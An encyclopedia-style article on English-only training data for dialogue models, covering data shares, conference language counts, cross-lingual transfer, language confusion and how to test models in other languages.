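# English-only training data for dialogue models and the ethics of language coverage in NLP research

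## What English-only training is and how it became an ethical question

A dialogue model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. The term covers early chatbots, telephone booking systems and general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Training is English-only when developers use only English data at a named stage of building the model. English has long been the default language of natural language processing (NLP), the field that makes software for human language, and many researchers have not thought the choice worth mentioning. Critics first objected on scientific grounds that results from one language are weak evidence for claims about language in general. An ethical objection followed, because the choice of training language also affects who gets a useful product.

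### How a dialogue model is made

Developers build a present-day dialogue model in stages, and they choose the languages afresh at each one.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers collect text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty over the whole collection. If 93% of the tokens are English, they supply 93% of the terms in that average, so a small improvement in predicting English can outweigh a much larger decline in predicting Swahili.

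A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers, makes it respond helpfully. In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. If all the judges read English, the model learns what counts as a polite, clear or safe answer from English examples. Testing determines which faults the developers find before release, though it does not change the model itself.

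A model can therefore be English-only at one stage and not at another. Suppose a university group downloads a model pretrained on dozens of languages, then tunes it on English requests and tests it in English. Neither "English" nor "multilingual" describes all three stages. The tuned model may well answer questions in Turkish, since ability in one language can come from training in another (cross-lingual transfer), but the group hasn't measured how well it does so.

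OpenAI's early models were trained mostly, but not entirely, on English, and the share differed by training stage. Brown and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that 93% of GPT-3's pretraining data was English by word count. When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, more than 96% of their tuning data was English.

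### English in the data

The earliest chatbots, such as ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in 1966, ran on hand-written rules and needed no training data. Once researchers began to train systems on examples, they needed corpora, or collections of recorded or written conversations. Neural networks raised the requirement to hundreds of millions or billions of words. Researchers building such a system had to work in a language for which somebody had already collected that much conversation.

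*A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) covers only spoken and written English. The datasets it lists include 15,000 telephone dialogues about bus schedules, 930,000 technical-support dialogues about the Ubuntu operating system, and 1.7 billion comments from the forum site Reddit. Two of the listed datasets also have material in other languages, which the limit to English left out. Verbmobil, a set of conversations about scheduling appointments, exists in English, German and Japanese, but the survey gives only the English figures. CHILDES, a database of child language, holds about 10 million English words and roughly as many in other languages.

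Because of that restriction, the survey cannot be used to estimate what fraction of the world's dialogue data was English in 2015, but it shows what a newcomer would have found in a standard guide to the subject. The English in it was also of particular kinds, such as scripts of American films, 100 million words of American soap opera, and telephone calls between North Americans without a Southern accent. Serban and colleagues wrote that the speakers in an ideal corpus would represent the true population of the system's users. By that standard, a corpus can fall short by leaving out regional and social varieties of English as well as other languages.

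Web-scale pretraining made dialogue models less dependent on dialogue corpora, but English still dominated their training data. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports that 89.7% of the Meta model's pretraining data was English. Another 8.4% was text whose language could not be identified, some of it computer code, and German, the largest identified language after English, made up 0.17%. A year later, Meta reported that 8% of the tokens in Llama 3's data mix were multilingual, with code, mathematics and general knowledge counted separately. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025 with a much larger non-English share, which its developers put at 40%, across more than 1,000 languages.

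These percentages are hard to compare because one is a share of words and another a share of tokens, and some mixes count code separately. A small share of a huge collection can also be a lot of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and 8% of that is about 1.2 trillion, four times the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3 across all languages. But that total doesn't show how the text is divided among languages, and the training data may include plenty of Spanish and almost no Wolof.

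### English at the conferences

The research literature has a similar skew. The field's main annual meeting is the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which has regional offshoots such as the European EACL. In a 2019 essay for The Gradient, Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gathered seven counts of the languages studied at these conferences. Four were by Sabrina Mielke, one was by Robert Munro (2015), and two were Bender's own, including the count for 2008 in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (2009).

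| Conference | English | Next most common | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2004 | 87% | Chinese, 9% | Mielke |
| ACL 2008 | 63% | German and Chinese, 4% each | Bender |
| ACL 2008 | 87% | Chinese, 16% | Mielke |
| EACL 2009 | 55% | German, 7% | Bender |
| ACL 2012 | 86% | Chinese, 23% | Mielke |
| ACL 2015 | 75% | Chinese, 5% | Munro |
| ACL 2016 | 90% | Chinese, 13% | Mielke |

The two figures for 2008 describe the same conference but use different denominators. Mielke divided by the number of papers, so a paper that covered both English and Chinese counted once for each language, and her percentages can add up to more than 100. Bender divided by the number of studies, counting each language in a paper as a separate study. She found 128 studies in the 119 long papers, and 81 of those studies (63%) were on English.

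Counting papers can give a very different English share from counting studies, where each language in a paper counts separately. If nine papers cover only English and a tenth tests a grammar-analysis program on English and twelve other languages, English appears in all ten papers, or 100%, but accounts for only ten of the 22 studies, or 45%. One ACL 2008 paper did use thirteen datasets in this way, and it lowered the English share by itself. Bender also put work on language pairs, mostly machine translation, in a separate table, where every pair included English. Adding those 41 pair studies to the other 128 would raise the English share from 63% to 72%.

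Munro instead had crowdsourced workers read about 300 abstracts, and he split the credit when an abstract named several languages, so a paper on English and Chinese gave half a point to each. All of these methods are valid, but Mielke's measures how often English appears, while Bender's measures how much of the total effort goes to it. The table supports a claim that English rose or fell between two years only if the same person counted both, and Mielke's own figures range only from 86% to 90%.

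Later counts measure how many papers use only English. *Square One Bias in NLP* (2022) examined the 461 papers presented orally at ACL 2021 and found that almost 70% evaluated only on English. In the newest and largest count, *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues classified 7,906 papers from review cycles between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 6,152 (78%) use only English. Another 350 study a single language other than English, and about half of those are on Chinese. The rest comprise 903 papers that name several languages, 333 that are multilingual but don't fully name the languages, and 168 that involve no natural language.

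A model labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and its labels fully matched human labels on 93% of a 100-paper sample. It was designed to assume English when an abstract named no language but used a well-known English test set. That assumption is usually right, but it means part of the 78% is inferred. The public review data also come mostly from accepted papers.

The drop from Mielke's 90% in 2016 to 78% now is not good evidence that English appears in fewer papers than it did a decade ago. Mielke's figure includes papers that study English together with other languages, while the new one excludes them. The comparable figure now is between 78%, if none of the multilingual papers in the new count include English, and 93%, if all of them do. It is probably towards the top of that range.

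### Six classes of language

Researchers often defend the choice of English by pointing to the available data, and English does have more of it. According to Bender's essay in The Gradient, as of August 2019 one catalogue of language resources listed 961 items for English and another 121 for American English, compared with 216 for German and 103 for Mandarin Chinese.

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six groups based on this imbalance, measuring how much labelled data and plain unlabelled text each language had. The classification is still widely used in the field. Labelled data includes sentences with their grammar marked and questions with correct answers. They measured it by counting each language's datasets in two large catalogues, and they measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages.

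| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, "the Winners" | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |
| 4, "the Underdogs" | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 3, "the Rising Stars" | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 2, "the Hopefuls" | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 1, "the Scraping-Bys" | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
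| 0, "the Left-Behinds" | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |

Languages in class 4 have nearly as much unlabelled text as those in class 5 but fewer labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but little labelled data. Class 0 languages have almost no labelled or unlabelled text, so Joshi and colleagues expected pretraining on unlabelled text to widen their disadvantage.

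The bottom row shows a different degree of neglect depending on whether one counts languages or people. Class 0 alone holds 88% of languages, so by that count the neglect is nearly total. It is smaller when measured in people but still very large, since classes 0 and 1 together have about two billion speakers. A developer who added the other six languages of class 5 to an English model would reach far more people than one who added six from class 0, but would leave the number of unserved languages almost unchanged.

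A language with few resources can still have many speakers. By the paper's figures, Amharic has 22 million speakers and Swahili has 18 million, and both are in class 2. Kabyle, with 5.6 million, is in class 1 with Breton, which has 210,000. The paper opens by comparing two unnamed national languages. The first has 29 million native speakers, two million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets in the same two catalogues. The second has 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and two datasets. The difference in population is too small to explain that gap. The classes date from 2020, so the position of any single language may have changed, and Wikipedia is only a rough measure of how much people write in a language.

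### Who uses chatbots now

The mismatch between training languages and users' languages was largely hypothetical while chatbots were mainly research prototypes, but it no longer is. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (30 June 2026) provides the most direct evidence. People who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic speakers.

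OpenAI counts each user under the language they use in the most messages. The figure covers only adults on free or paid individual plans who were active in the seven days before the start of the month. A bilingual person who writes 60% of their messages in English counts as an English user, so the method probably understates how many people sometimes use ChatGPT in another language.

Over half of ChatGPT's users converse with it mainly in a language other than English. Europa Press' *OpenAI ya cuenta con más de mil millones de usuarios activos* (2026) reported that the company had more than one billion active users in August. OpenAI's later figure of 1.2 billion a week may count some people more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* pointed out, because one person can have several accounts or devices. Even if the true total is much lower, over half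 of it is still hundreds of millions of people.

Most of these users do not necessarily speak a low-resource language, since the three leading languages are all on the list of comparatively well-resourced ones that Bender drew up in 2019. But among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained the most in relative share since July 2023, according to OpenAI, and use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. 杨 (2026), citing interviews in the Indian press, reported in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* that India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. OpenAI's managing director there, Prabhjeet Singh, said that most of India does not use English as its main language and that the company's real focus is Hindi and the regional languages. A developer who tunes and tests only in English is now checking the product for a minority of these users.

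### From a scientific objection to an ethical one

In a 2009 paper about method, Bender argued that a system can depend on English even if nobody has written any rules of English into it. Researchers at the time often described systems without such rules as language-independent. An n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words just before it, works well for English partly because English words have few forms and come in a fairly fixed order. In a language where one verb has dozens of forms, each form is rare in the data, so the same model has far fewer examples of each to learn from.

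Bender also cited test results for a program by Dasgupta and Ng that split words into their meaningful parts. They had tested it, with unusual care for the period, on English, Bengali, Finnish and Turkish. It scored 79.4 out of 100 for accuracy in English, 66.5 in Finnish and 66.2 in Turkish. Bender suspected that the program relied on finding bare word roots in the text, which are common in English but not in Finnish or Turkish. Of the 16 papers at ACL 2008 that explicitly claimed their methods worked across languages, only seven had tested more than one.

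Ten years later, her essay in The Gradient added a moral argument to the scientific one. Language technology can match patients to medical studies, tutor learners and translate documents, and she argued that these benefits should be available to everyone. Even a keyboard or a spell checker adds to the value of a language, which can affect its speakers' self-esteem and schooling. Joshi and colleagues worried that speakers of class 0 languages who find no technology in their own language may eventually drift towards a class 5 language, which would widen the gap again.

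Anyone who builds or studies a dialogue model in English now has to justify the choice of language in three respects, and a justification in one does not cover the others.

A study of English can be excellent science about English, but problems arise when researchers generalize its results to other languages. Even the high-resource languages together are a narrow base for general claims. Joshi and colleagues examined a database of how languages differ, covering features such as word order and the marking of negation. Of its 1,139 categories, 549 occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of the languages of classes 3 to 5. Today's models are not n-gram models, and breaking words into pieces eases the problem of rare forms. The failures of 2009 therefore do not necessarily apply to them, and researchers need to measure how much a given model transfers from English.

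A study that carefully limits its claims to English may be good science and still be unfair, if it adds to a stock of tools that serve English speakers first. Wider coverage does not necessarily benefit speakers of other languages, even when a paper says it will. Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, read 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource NLP. Reducing inequality was a stated goal in 48% of them and serving communities in 55%, but the evidence that the work would do either was often weak or missing. They picked the papers partly for prominence and partly with search terms such as "revival" and "decolonization", so the percentages do not describe the whole field. Bender noted in her essay that some language technology serves surveillance, and a community may be better off without it. What developers owe to speakers of other languages depends on the product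 and on who bears the burden, and ethical positions on the question differ sharply.

Disclosure is the easiest of the three duties to meet, and it applies even to people who reject every other criticism of English-only work. In many of the 2008 papers, Bender had to infer the language from the data sources or the examples because the papers did not state it. Her demand that a paper always name its language, even when it is English, later became known as the Bender Rule. For a dialogue model, readers also need to know at which stages the developers used only English, which varieties of English the data contain, and which languages the model has been tested in.

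## Choosing the training languages and predicting what English carries over

Developers usually choose English-only data for practical reasons. English examples are plentiful and cheap, developers can read them, using a single language keeps experiments comparable, and part of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages. Each reason has some merit, but how much depends largely on the model's pretraining text, which the people who tune the model seldom control.

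### The practical case for English

A university group that can afford 5,000 example requests and answers can download good ones in English for free. If it divides the same budget among ten languages, it gets 500 examples in each and has to find writers for the nine other languages. Even specialists lack data in other languages. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) worked at the AI company Cohere on making models answer in the user's language, and the multilingual tuning mixture in their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, was still 90% English because of this shortage.

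Machine translation has weakened the argument from cost. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) tuned one version of Meta's Llama 2 on conversations people had written in other languages and another on machine translations of English conversations. The two versions gave about equally helpful answers. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) also got consistent gains from machine-translated data, which they recommend to practitioners because it requires no new collection. Translation saves less in languages that the software handles badly. Developers also still have to pay for computing, which costs more if they add translations to the English data instead of replacing some of it.

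The argument that researchers should be able to read their data is stronger. When Kew and colleagues tested Llama 2 in its least-represented languages (Greek, Hindi and Icelandic), an automatic check found that the answers were in the right language, but manual inspection found that most were nonsense. A team with no Hindi reader would have missed this in the Hindi answers. Still, this is a reason to work in languages that somebody on the team can read, which need not be English alone and for a group in Ankara would include Turkish.

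Researchers comparing two tuning methods have another reason to use one language, because a mixture adds differences in topic and quality that are unrelated to the methods. Parallel data, with the same examples translated into every language, removes most of this problem. Results from a single language also may not hold in others. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran the same training on nine models in eleven languages in *GRPO Beyond English*, and warn that conclusions from a single model or training language can mislead.

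Some developers also fear that other languages will take up capacity that English needs, a problem called the curse of multilinguality. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested this by training models of 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on between 25 and 400 languages. Adding languages did not significantly hurt performance, and performance in English did not necessarily drop as long as each language had enough tokens. In tuning, Dhaliwal and colleagues saw clear harm only in their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and only on one of two tasks. The objection should be weaker for larger models because they have more capacity to share.

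### Why "English" models can write other languages

A model trained on English can answer in Portuguese because hardly any large model is trained only on English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined the training data of three models that researchers generally described as English: BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They ran a language classifier on each line of six text collections and counted a line as non-English if the classifier labelled it that way with a confidence score above 0.6. For the largest collection, the web corpus C4, they classified the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total, and estimated the rest.

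Non-English text made up 0.22% of T5's training data and 0.78% of RoBERTa's. A classifier had already filtered other languages out of C4, the corpus T5 was trained on, but it missed some text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can remove all non-English text from a web-scale corpus, because classifiers make mistakes and there is too much text to check by hand.

They read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Most were in another language, but in a collection of stories, 55 of the 200 were English, many of them snippets of dialogue. Wrongly flagged lines were often short and in non-standard English. A developer who uses such a classifier to make a corpus purely English may therefore remove some varieties of English and still miss some German.

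To test whether the stray text mattered, Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia text in 41 languages and how well it supported part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on). RoBERTa did better in languages that had more text in its training data. For tagging with the model left unchanged, the rank correlation between the amount of text in a language and accuracy was 0.59 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.67 for the larger (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly). A language's grammatical similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. For T5 the correlation was only 0.13, partly because its vocabulary lacked many non-Latin characters and replaced them with a placeholder. Controlling for script raised the correlation to 0.31.

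A correlation cannot prove that the stray text caused the ability. The direct test would be to retrain the models on verified English, and for the reasons above nobody can easily do that. But the quantities are large enough to make the explanation plausible. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, 0.2% is

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000,000,000,

or two billion tokens, which is 20,000 novels at 100,000 tokens apiece. As with Llama 3, the total hides how the text is divided among languages. The most common foreign language in T5's data made up 0.05% of the whole, which would be 500 million tokens in the trillion-token corpus. A language with a thousandth of the non-English text would have two million tokens, or 20 novels.

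Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) argue in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* that most models still acquire languages other than English through "incidental multilingualism", as a side effect of collecting web text. One consequence is that a developer who starts from somebody else's model can't look up which languages it covers, because no major provider publishes a full list.

Asking a model which languages it supports doesn't help much either. Mukherjee and colleagues asked five leading models in 20 phrasings, and Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from one language to 183, depending on the wording. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and checked the result with a classifier. For Llama 4 Maverick, English was the only language that was listed and passed the check under all 20 phrasings.

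### Twelve models, each tuned on one language

If the ability comes from pretraining, tuning in English might be enough to bring it out. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They used Google Translate to translate 4,640 English requests and their answers into eleven other languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Estonian and Swahili. They then tuned twelve copies of PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, training each copy on the full set in a different language.

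To score the copies, they gave each one 617 new requests in every language. A larger PaLM 2 model compared each answer with one from the copy tuned on the language of the request. It judged each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The copy under test earned 1 point for winning both times, 0.5 for a split decision and 0 for losing both times. Its score is the average number of points, expressed as a percentage. A copy tuned on English that scores 50 in Finnish is level with the copy tuned on Finnish. A score of 30 could mean that it won 30% of the comparisons and lost the rest.

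All twelve copies could follow instructions in languages they had not been tuned on. The English copy had the best average, and the Italian and Spanish copies also scored consistently high. Even the weakest copy, tuned on Hindi, scored above 30 in nine of the eleven other languages.

The researchers then replaced some of the English examples with examples in other languages, keeping the total number fixed. Replacing 1%, about 40 examples spread over eleven languages, or fewer than four each, clearly improved the scores in those languages. In a second version with only five added languages, the same small replacement also helped six languages that had no tuning examples at all. Four examples cannot teach a model Estonian, so the improvement must come from what it had already learned in pretraining.

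At the other extreme, they split the examples evenly among all twelve languages. The resulting model matched or beat the single-language copies in eight of the twelve, though it had only a twelfth as many examples in each language. English performance declined as the share of English examples shrank. In languages left out of tuning, average scores rose to almost 50 as the number of tuning languages went from one to four, then levelled off.

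The score is weak because its baseline differs by language. A score of 50 in Swahili means that a model is as good as one tuned on Swahili, but the Swahili-tuned model may be much worse than the English-tuned one. Shaham and colleagues had people rate the baseline models in only four languages, English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, and the ratings were good. The experiment therefore supports a claim about how well tuning transfers, but not the claim that speakers of all twelve languages would get an equally good product.

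### When pretraining was mostly English

Kew and colleagues asked much the same question about models pretrained mostly on English and found less support for English-only tuning. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 of these with Spanish ones, another 200 with Russian ones, and so on up to six languages. GPT-3.5 graded the tuned models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

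Helpfulness in languages other than English rose sharply when 200 Spanish conversations replaced about 6% of the training data. It levelled off at three training languages, and whether the tested language was among them made little difference. German and Hungarian improved along with Spanish. Kew and colleagues concluded that two or three tuning languages are necessary and sufficient for models of this kind. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave much better answers in languages other than English but still needed a second tuning language.

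The difference in pretraining explains most of the disagreement over whether a second language is necessary. Shaham and colleagues found that PaLM 2 answered in the language of the request, whatever language they had tuned it on. Llama 2, whose pretraining data was about 90% English, tended to switch to English after English-only tuning. Kew and colleagues gave every answer in the wrong language the lowest grade, so part of the jump in helpfulness came from the model no longer switching to English. A few hundred Spanish conversations trained it to answer people in their own language, and this carried over to German.

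Two other results fit this account. Adding languages improved conversation and sentence simplification, where the answer has to be in a particular language, but brought no consistent gain on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter. Conversation in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic stayed poor however many languages were in the training mix, since a model that has seen hardly any Icelandic gains little from a habit of answering in it.

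The two studies also differed in their judges, model sizes and tuning methods, so this is not a controlled comparison. In both, though, most of the benefit came from the first few added languages.

### Answers in the wrong language

Marchisio and colleagues directly studied the slip into English, which they named language confusion. They prompted a range of models in 15 languages and measured the percentage of answers in which every line was in the right language. Meta's conversation-tuned Llama 3 70B averaged 46%, with 98% in Spanish and 0% in Korean.

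Instruction tuning probably caused the Llama 2 model to respond in the wrong language. On six languages with non-European roots or scripts, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the model scored 98.5% for responding in the right language before tuning and 6% after it. The untuned model was not necessarily more useful, since untuned models often translate or continue a request instead of answering it.

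Meta has not published enough about its tuning data to settle the matter, so Marchisio and colleagues ran their own experiment on Cohere's Command R. The untuned model answered in the right language 86.2% of the time. English-only instruction tuning lowered that to 77.8%, and adding English-only preference tuning lowered it to 74.3%. When they made 10% of the instruction data multilingual instead, the figure was 98.3%.

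That remedy did not help when an English request asked for an answer in another language, as in "Reply in Turkish". Models with English-only and multilingual instruction tuning both scored about 78% on such requests. The remedy also did not stop single English words from appearing in otherwise correct answers, and preference tuning made that fault more common with either kind of data.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined how the switch happens in the smaller Llama 3 8B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off which next words are most likely at each layer. In the early and middle layers, these words were mostly English, even when the prompt was in Arabic or Turkish. In the last few layers, words in the right language overtook the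 English ones in successful answers but not in failed ones.

The first word in the wrong language then caused the rest of the answer to switch too. When Nie and colleagues replaced only that token with the one from a multilingually tuned version of the same model, the share of answers fully in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingually tuned version itself scored 96.8%. This helps explain why so little data is enough. The model can already produce the right words, and tuning only has to make the last step reliable.

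Models now rarely switch entirely to English when they are used in other widely used languages. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 with better multilingual tuning, passed 99% of the time on the test that Llama 3 had passed 46% of the time. Smaller lapses persisted, however. In *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Alibaba checked models' translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai for stray characters. Unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57% of GPT-5's answers and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's, and unwanted Latin letters appeared in 0.67% and 0.35%, respectively. The rates for Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B were higher, at 2.27% for Chinese or Japanese characters and 5.07% for Latin letters.

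Models still have trouble mainly with low-resource languages and with conversations that mix languages. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write long texts in 141 languages. All five kept to the requested language almost perfectly in the best-resourced class of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, and they clearly diverged only in the two lowest classes. On shorter tasks, when the models could not handle a request, they usually produced something wrong instead of declining. *OLA* (2026) describes models that inserted Chinese or Cyrillic characters partway through their answer to a question that mixed Korean and English.

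### How far English tuning carries in newer models

Responding in the right language is a minimal requirement. Recent experiments also measure how much skill transfers from English to other languages, and most find that English-only tuning works but is rarely the best choice.

Dhaliwal and colleagues did 220 tuning runs on Qwen and Gemma models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models learned either to solve school mathematics problems or to write correct commands to other software. Adding one language to the English data raised accuracy in that language by a median of 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in the software task. Languages that were not in the tuning data gained 1.6 and 3.4 points. English gained 3.4 and 0.9, and improved in 75% of the comparisons.

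The gain in English is surprising, but it does not show that a developer should replace English examples with Spanish ones. Each added language came with a full set of translated examples, so a model trained on two languages had twice the data. This was deliberate, to keep the amount of English constant. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) gives a developer with a fixed budget another reason for caution. In its experiments, adding translated examples to English training raised average accuracy in other languages from 51.7% to 55.8%, and in low-resource languages from 29.5% to 36.3%, with the first added language bringing the largest single gain. But the reported gaps imply that English accuracy fell slightly, from 79.2% to 78.4%, or four questions in 500.

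Dobler and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a further training stage in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. They gave every run the same number of steps, whether the problems were in one language or in an even mixture of eleven. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, across nine models on new problems of the kinds used in training.

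| Language of the training problems | Tested in English | French | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 25.9 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Even mixture of eleven | 23.8 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| The test language only | 25.9 | 25.6 | 31.2 | 32.2 |

Training on English produced 85% of the gain in French that training on French did, but only 54% of the gain in Swahili that training on Swahili did. The even mixture lowered English performance by about two points and did not improve Swahili performance much, with Swahili making up only one problem in eleven. So a few examples can be enough to make a model answer in Swahili, but teaching it to reason well from Swahili problems takes many more.

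English is also no longer an especially good source language. On types of problem absent from training, models trained in Russian improved more than models trained in English in 11 of the 14 test languages, though mostly by less than a point. Some combinations of model and training language also severely reduced performance in other languages, which an English test would not have revealed. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) examined a method that involves no training, in which the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and found that English examples transferred worst of all the languages tested. Shaham and colleagues' finding that English was the best single tuning language may therefore be specific to their model and task.

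Some knowledge is specific to one language and does not transfer to others. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tuned a model on English data to detect and respond to hate speech. The model could generally apply this skill in other languages, but it did poorly on slurs, since knowing English slurs does not help with Polish ones. It also often translated its input into English without being told to.

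The evidence on preference tuning is more favourable to English. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarizes a study in which Dang and colleagues tuned a model on preferences in up to 23 languages. Training on English preferences alone improved results in other languages by up to 7%, while training on several languages raised win rates by up to 19% in languages left out of the data.

*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses English preference judgements to train a model on its own answers in other languages. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and a second model, trained on English preferences but built on a multilingual base, scored them. Training then pushed the first model towards the highest-scoring answer and away from one that scored about two standard deviations below the average for that prompt. Because the method uses only the difference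 between two scores, marking all Danish answers too low does no harm as long as the scoring model ranks them in roughly the right order. The tuned models beat their original versions in 28 of 30 comparisons across 15 languages. However, other models judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't show that English preferences match what Danish speakers consider polite or clear.

In the same experiment, when the researchers simply trained the models to imitate translated answers, scores fell in nearly every language, by as much as 11.3 points. Dhaliwal, Kew and their colleagues had good results with translation, probably because they began with models that had only been through pretraining, while the models in *CroCo* had already been tuned by their makers and had more ability to lose.

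### Choosing languages for a fixed budget

Suppose again that a group can use 5,000 tuning examples. It should first test what its starting model can already do by giving it a few dozen ordinary requests in each language the group hopes to serve and having a fluent speaker read the answers. A language classifier is not enough, as the Icelandic case showed. The group can then tune one version on English alone and compare it with the original. Even this rough check distinguishes four situations.

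1. English-only tuning is enough if the product serves only English speakers, or if the tuned model answers well in the other languages too. This is most likely when the starting model had broadly multilingual pretraining and the other languages are well resourced. It is also likely when the output is a label or a letter, unless the task depends on local knowledge, as slurs do.

2. A small multilingual share pays if the model can write a language well but drifts into English or follows instructions less reliably. Replacing between 1% and 10% of the English examples, or 50 to 500 of the 5,000, covers the range that worked for Shaham, Kew, Marchisio and their colleagues. Two to four languages bring most of the benefit. Translations will do if a fluent speaker checks them. If the starting model is already a finished chatbot, preference tuning on its own answers is safer than imitation of translated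 ones.

3. A large share is necessary if the model writes the language understandably but performs much worse in it, as with Swahili in the experiments by Dobler and colleagues. No fixed percentage follows from their results, but one part in eleven recovered less than a quarter of the difference between English-only and Swahili-only training. The group will probably have to accept somewhat weaker English, or tune a separate model for Swahili.

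4. No division of the 5,000 examples will help if the answers are fluent-looking nonsense, because pretraining included too little of the language. The group can switch to a model that has seen more of it, or continue pretraining on ordinary text in that language, which takes millions of tokens at the least. If it can do neither, it should leave the language out and tell users so, since the model itself will rarely refuse.

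## Testing a dialogue model in other languages

A few dozen requests read by a fluent speaker are enough to choose training data, but not to decide whether a product is ready for release in Turkish or Swahili. For that, a developer has to choose languages, obtain test conversations, find judges and report the scores. English can influence the result at each step, even when the test is entirely in Turkish.

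### Choosing the languages

The test should cover the languages that the intended users write in, whether or not the developer tuned the model on them. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) observed in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, mostly covers the languages of the tuning data. But a model can also answer in languages that appeared only as stray text in its pretraining data, and users may discover this before the developer does.

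A developer who can test only a few languages learns more if they are dissimilar. Dobler and colleagues found that English training carried over to French much better than to Swahili, so a test in French, Spanish and German would probably overstate how well a model works in other languages. For *Cross-Lingual Dialogue Dataset Creation via Outline-Based Generation*, Majewska, Razumovskaia and colleagues (2022) chose Arabic, Indonesian, Russian and Swahili, which belong to four language families and use three scripts. In practice, the choice often depends on who can check the results. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) limited their test in *MEDAL* to six well-resourced languages because of a shortage of annotators.

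### What translation leaves English

The cheapest way to obtain conversations in a new language is to translate English ones. The labels carry over, and scores are easy to compare across languages because every language has the same conversations. *MULTI³WOZ* (Hu, Zhou et al., 2023) lists five earlier multilingual datasets for task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps the user do something specific, such as book a table. Four of the five relied on translation.

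Machine translations need checking. Language experts reviewed 200 translated question-and-answer pairs per language for *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) and edited 72% of them, ranging from 43% in Turkish to 86% in Chinese.

A translation can also be correct and still fail as conversation. Majewska and colleagues give an example, professionally translated into Russian, in which a user wants a flat that allows pets. The assistant offers one at Alma Apartments for $1,900 a month. When the user arranges a visit, the assistant confirms it with "Ваш визит запланирован" ("Your visit is scheduled"). Every sentence keeps its English meaning, but Russian speakers usually avoid the passive in conversation, and they rarely use this verb, a relative of the English "plan", for an appointment a few days away. The translation also keeps the American flat's name and price.

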